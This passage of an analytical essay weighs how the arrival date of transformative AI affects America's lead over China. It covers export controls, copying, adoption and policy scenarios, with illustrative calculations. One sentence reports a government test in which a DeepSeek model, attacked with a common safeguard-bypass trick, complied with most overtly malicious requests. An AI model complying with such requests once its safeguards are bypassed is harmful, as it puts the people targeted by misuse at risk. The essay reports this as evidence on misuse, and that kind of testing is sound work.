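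All of these policies would help Anthropic's business. Its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips and less to copy, and the government would help it find foreign customers. In July the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models inside the United States, according to Semafor's *AI is driving geopolitical instability, officials warn*. Such limits would protect both companies from cheaper competition. Independent researchers agree with Anthropic about China's chip shortage, but a lead of 12 to 24 months has much less support. By the compute formula, a 24-month lead would require effective compute to grow far more slowly than it seems to be growing now.

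Anthropic also says that the competition has no finish line. In that case, a lead in 2028 is valuable only if it lasts or the United States uses it to gain something lasting. Better-defended computer networks would be one such gain, and safer AI could be another. Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser, says in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that he wants the country to build a lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety.

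### Why an early date favours America

The AI Futures Project also thinks America is likely to win an early race. But it says China will be in a strong position if AI doesn't start to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s, because China will by then have more of its own chips and plenty of electricity to run them.

How long America's lead lasts depends partly on how strictly Washington enforces its chip controls. The forecasters think that with weak enforcement, a slight lead in 2027 would shrink almost to nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, they expect a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond. On these figures, America could be in a better position in 2033 with strict enforcement than in 2029 with weak enforcement.

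In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. That period ends between spring 2028 and spring 2029, so it covers at most the first half of the early-arrival window. Epoch is much less certain about the outcome after that. It depends on export rules, smuggling and how badly Beijing wants AGI, and Epoch sees signs of growing interest in China's latest five-year plan.

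CSIS is more optimistic than the AI Futures Project about America's chances after 2030, because it looks mainly at how many chips China will need, while the AI Futures Project looks at how many China will be able to make. Both could be right about the part they examine. But CSIS also warns that China might find a way around the shortage, just as it came to dominate electric cars without first mastering petrol engines. It thinks Washington might not learn of a major Chinese breakthrough until a year or two afterwards. Such a surprise becomes more likely the longer the contest lasts.

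An early date would also make each month of lead more valuable. China would have had less time to secure its networks, protect its nuclear forces or replace American technology. If AI research sped up in 2029, American companies could run many more AI researchers than Chinese companies could, because their advantage in chips would still be large. If the same speed-up came in 2037, the two countries might be almost level when it began.

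### What there would be too little time for

If transformative AI arrived early, most American firms and government agencies would still be organised for older technology. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI has no single threshold that gives whoever crosses it a decisive advantage, and that the economic gains go to the country that spreads AI fastest. The piece puts America's lead at two to three months, which is shorter than the best measurements suggest, but its point about adoption would apply equally to a country six months ahead.

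Companies would also have little time to secure their models. They would need to protect their data centres, check their staff and suppliers, and close off ways for spies to copy the weights, all while building new models as fast as they could. If someone stole the weights in 2029, the United States could lose its lead when it was most valuable.

The shortage of time matters even more for keeping AI under control. If transformative AI arrives in 2036 instead of 2029, safety researchers will have seven more years to work on the problem, which is more time than any lead that anyone expects could give them. The extra years would help less if companies kept racing, and by then the best models might be Chinese. Anthropic cites a test by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, in which an older DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common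 trick to bypass its safeguards. American models complied with 8 percent. The test concerned misuse, not loss of control, but it is a reason to care which country's developers are ahead.

Diplomats need time as well. Regular American-Chinese talks on AI began only in autumn 2026, and The Cairo Review argues that competition between the two countries has already held back an international framework for safe AI. According to Semafor, top Chinese researchers have warned that AI has "reduced the scope for diplomacy" by speeding up decisions.

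These are good reasons to prefer a later date, but they don't show that the lead would be worth less if the date were early. A badly prepared country would find it harder to turn its lead into power, but it would also have a greater need for a few spare months to test its models and repair its software. Someone who wants the lead for safety can therefore accept all these objections and still conclude that it would matter more in 2029 than later.

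### Three arrival dates

| | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Early 2030s | Late 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | China still well short | China may make large numbers if enforcement stays weak | China probably self-sufficient, even under strict controls |
| Model lead | About six months to a year | Anything from almost none to about a year | Very uncertain, and China could be ahead |
| Energy and industry | America can probably power its chips, but China can build more machines | China's spare electricity becomes more useful | Probably a large Chinese advantage unless America builds much more |
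| Adoption | Mainly software firms, offices and intelligence agencies | Many more firms and some armed forces | Potentially most of both economies |
| Security | A determined state could probably steal a model | Companies have time to build safer data centres | Theft matters less if China's own models are as good |
| Control | Two or three more years of research | Roughly four to seven more years | Nine or more years |

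The last column is little better than guesswork, because the late 2030s are about as far away as 2016, when few people would have described today's AI industry correctly. The early 2030s may be the most interesting case, because American policy in the next few years could still make a large difference to the outcome. Transformative AI arriving then is also well within the range of informed opinion. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years (2029 to 2031, counting from 2026) if scaling laws continue to hold, though he adds that other researchers are more sceptical.

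How much China's energy advantage matters depends on when transformative AI arrives. China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, according to The Cipher Brief, but this will help its AI companies much more once Chinese factories can make enough chips to use the power.

### How much of the lead could anyone use?

A simple illustration shows how these changes work against one another:

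usable lead = lead at arrival − months lost to copying − months needed to put the capability to use.

"Lead at arrival" means how long China would need to catch up if it couldn't copy anything. Today's measured lead of six or seven months already reflects copying, so subtracting the effect of copying from it would count that effect twice. The numbers below are hypothetical, though those for 2029 are close to current estimates.

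| Case | Lead at arrival | Lost to copying | Needed for use | Usable lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software, 2029 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 months |
| New software for existing drones, 2029 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 4 months |
| Automating factories, 2029 | 12 | 5 | 30 | −23 months |
| Automating factories, with Anthropic's longest lead | 24 | 0 | 30 | −6 months |
| Repairing software after China steals the model | 12 | 12 | 1 | −1 month |
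| Repairing software, early 2030s, weak chip controls | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 month |
| Automating factories, early 2030s, weak chip controls | 4 | 2 | 18 | −16 months |

The time needed for use usually determines whether the usable lead is positive or negative, because it ranges from weeks to years while the other two numbers vary much less. In the 2029 cases without theft, the usable lead is positive for anything that takes less than seven months. Some software work takes much less time than that. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, after getting access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. A factory programme that took two and a half years would take longer than even a 24-month lead with no copying.

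Hacking and software repair take so little time that almost nothing except the theft of a model could erase America's advantage in them in 2029.

A negative number means that China has an equivalent model before the United States has finished putting its own to use, not that China is ahead. From then on, as with the armed forces, the result would depend on how quickly each country adopted its model.

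In the illustration, moving arrival from 2029 to the early 2030s cuts the usable lead in software repair from six months to one. It also moves the figure for factories seven months closer to zero, because firms would have more time to prepare.

With strict chip controls, the lead in the early 2030s might be as long as in 2029. The usable lead in software repair would then stay at six months, and the lead would be 11 months too short for the factories instead of 16.

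### Eight possible futures

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman think most arguments about AI strategy rest on unstated guesses about the future. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the best models. They combine the possible answers into eight futures.

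| Is copying easy? | Is China racing? | If AI reaches superintelligence | If AI levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | An arms race, with the strictest export controls possible | A long contest in innovation, in which controls still slow China |
| No | No | America alone at the top, with room to slow down for safety | A comfortable American lead |
| Yes | Yes | Rapid spread to many countries, so defence matters most | A race to sell and adopt AI, in which controls help less and may backfire |
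| Yes | No | A brief American monopoly | A contest like the one over 5G networks, probably with mostly open-source models |

The date superintelligence arrives affects the questions Sullivan and Feldman ask, although they don't ask about the date itself. If it came in 2029, the United States would probably be somewhere between being the only country with it and holding a brief monopoly. China doesn't appear to be racing for a decisive result by then, and copying seems to recover up to about half of the lead. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately once America succeeded. In the 2030s, China could copy more easily with a better supply of chips, which copying also requires.

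The scheme is most useful for exposing disagreements. Sullivan called the Trump administration's decision to sell H200 chips to China "nuts". The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent ...* (2026) used Sullivan's framework to defend the decision. It argued that progress had stalled, so strict controls would only shut American suppliers out of the best part of the world's largest chip market. The claim about progress now looks wrong. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six weeks later, and by August Claude was leading a quarter of the company's research. But the rest of the argument would still be reasonable if superintelligence were decades away.

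### Export controls when nobody knows the date

Beliefs about timing have shaped the chip controls for years. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many people in Washington came to think after ChatGPT's release that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to the first country to build it. Restricting China's access to chips to slow its progress followed naturally from those beliefs.

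Policies also differ in how soon they take effect. A limit on chip sales can affect Chinese models within a year or two, since companies need time to install chips and train with them. Limits on chipmaking equipment take longer, because they reduce what Chinese factories can produce later. New American factories take even longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and needed about five years to start production, so a similar plant announced today would open around the end of 2031. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, Washington still has time to change who gets chips, but not to change where most of them are made.

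A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, argues more generally that new factories will come too late if AI takes off soon, and that the country that makes the best use of AI will gain most if it develops slowly. A chip-policy researcher replied that the years from 2025 to 2035 lie between those extremes and that, as Heim also argues, more chips would be an advantage even if both countries had equally good models. After further discussion, the post's author accepted that export controls would probably matter, but not that policies on where companies make chips would.

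The strongest objection to the controls is that if AI develops slowly, China may become self-sufficient in chips before transformative AI arrives. The controls will then have encouraged that self-sufficiency and cost American companies sales. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, therefore calls the debate about timing fundamental and recommends controls that the government can adapt.

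A rough calculation shows how much depends on the date. Suppose strict controls would add six months to the American lead in 2029, about what ChinaTalk expects from the November rule. Suppose they would also cost three months of lead in the late 2030s, because China would build its own chip industry sooner. If *p* is the chance of early arrival and a month is equally valuable at both dates, the controls are worthwhile when

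6*p* > 3(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3.

If a month in 2029 is worth twice as much, *p* only has to be above 20 percent. On these numbers, someone who puts the chance of early arrival at 10 percent should want looser controls, and someone who puts it at 40 percent should want strict ones, even if they agree about everything else.

Export controls may speed up China's own chip industry too much to be worth three months. Anthropic points out that Beijing's main chip programmes began years before the controls. China has also kept out Nvidia's H200 chips when Washington was willing to sell them, so it would probably seek independence even if America dropped every restriction. Still, the shortage gives Chinese companies a strong reason to buy and improve domestic chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says the controls have greatly accelerated China's effort, though Sanders, an analyst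 it quotes, thinks they still impose a large extra cost on Chinese AI.

If the export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking only a little, keeping them is safer while the arrival date of transformative AI is unknown. Washington can lift the controls later, but it can't take back chips that China has already bought.

### What works at any date

Better enforcement is useful whether policy is strict or lenient. Even the Trump administration's plan to sell H200s limits how many China can buy and bars military use, and officials can't enforce either condition without knowing where the chips go. Sanders thinks technology that checks a chip's location could reduce smuggling to negligible levels, and says Nvidia has reportedly built it.

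Repairing software, testing dangerous models and keeping a working crisis channel with Beijing would also help whenever transformative AI arrives. So would training officials and firms to use AI, though this would help more if they had time to finish first. Protecting model weights is most valuable while America is ahead, because it would help much less if China could easily build an equivalent model itself.

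A crash programme like the Manhattan Project is much riskier. Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might have to consider one if superintelligence were achievable, copying were hard and China were racing at full speed. They see no need for one if China isn't racing, and little value in a single national champion if rivals can quickly copy what it builds. Such a programme could also give China a reason to start racing.

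Sullivan and Feldman recommend that the government prepare a plan for each future and have intelligence agencies watch for signs of which one is coming. They suggest tracking how fast frontier AI is progressing, how quickly others reproduce new abilities, and how Chinese investment changes. If Beijing began pooling its companies' chips or accepting as many Nvidia H200s as it could get, that would be good evidence that it had also come to expect transformative AI soon.
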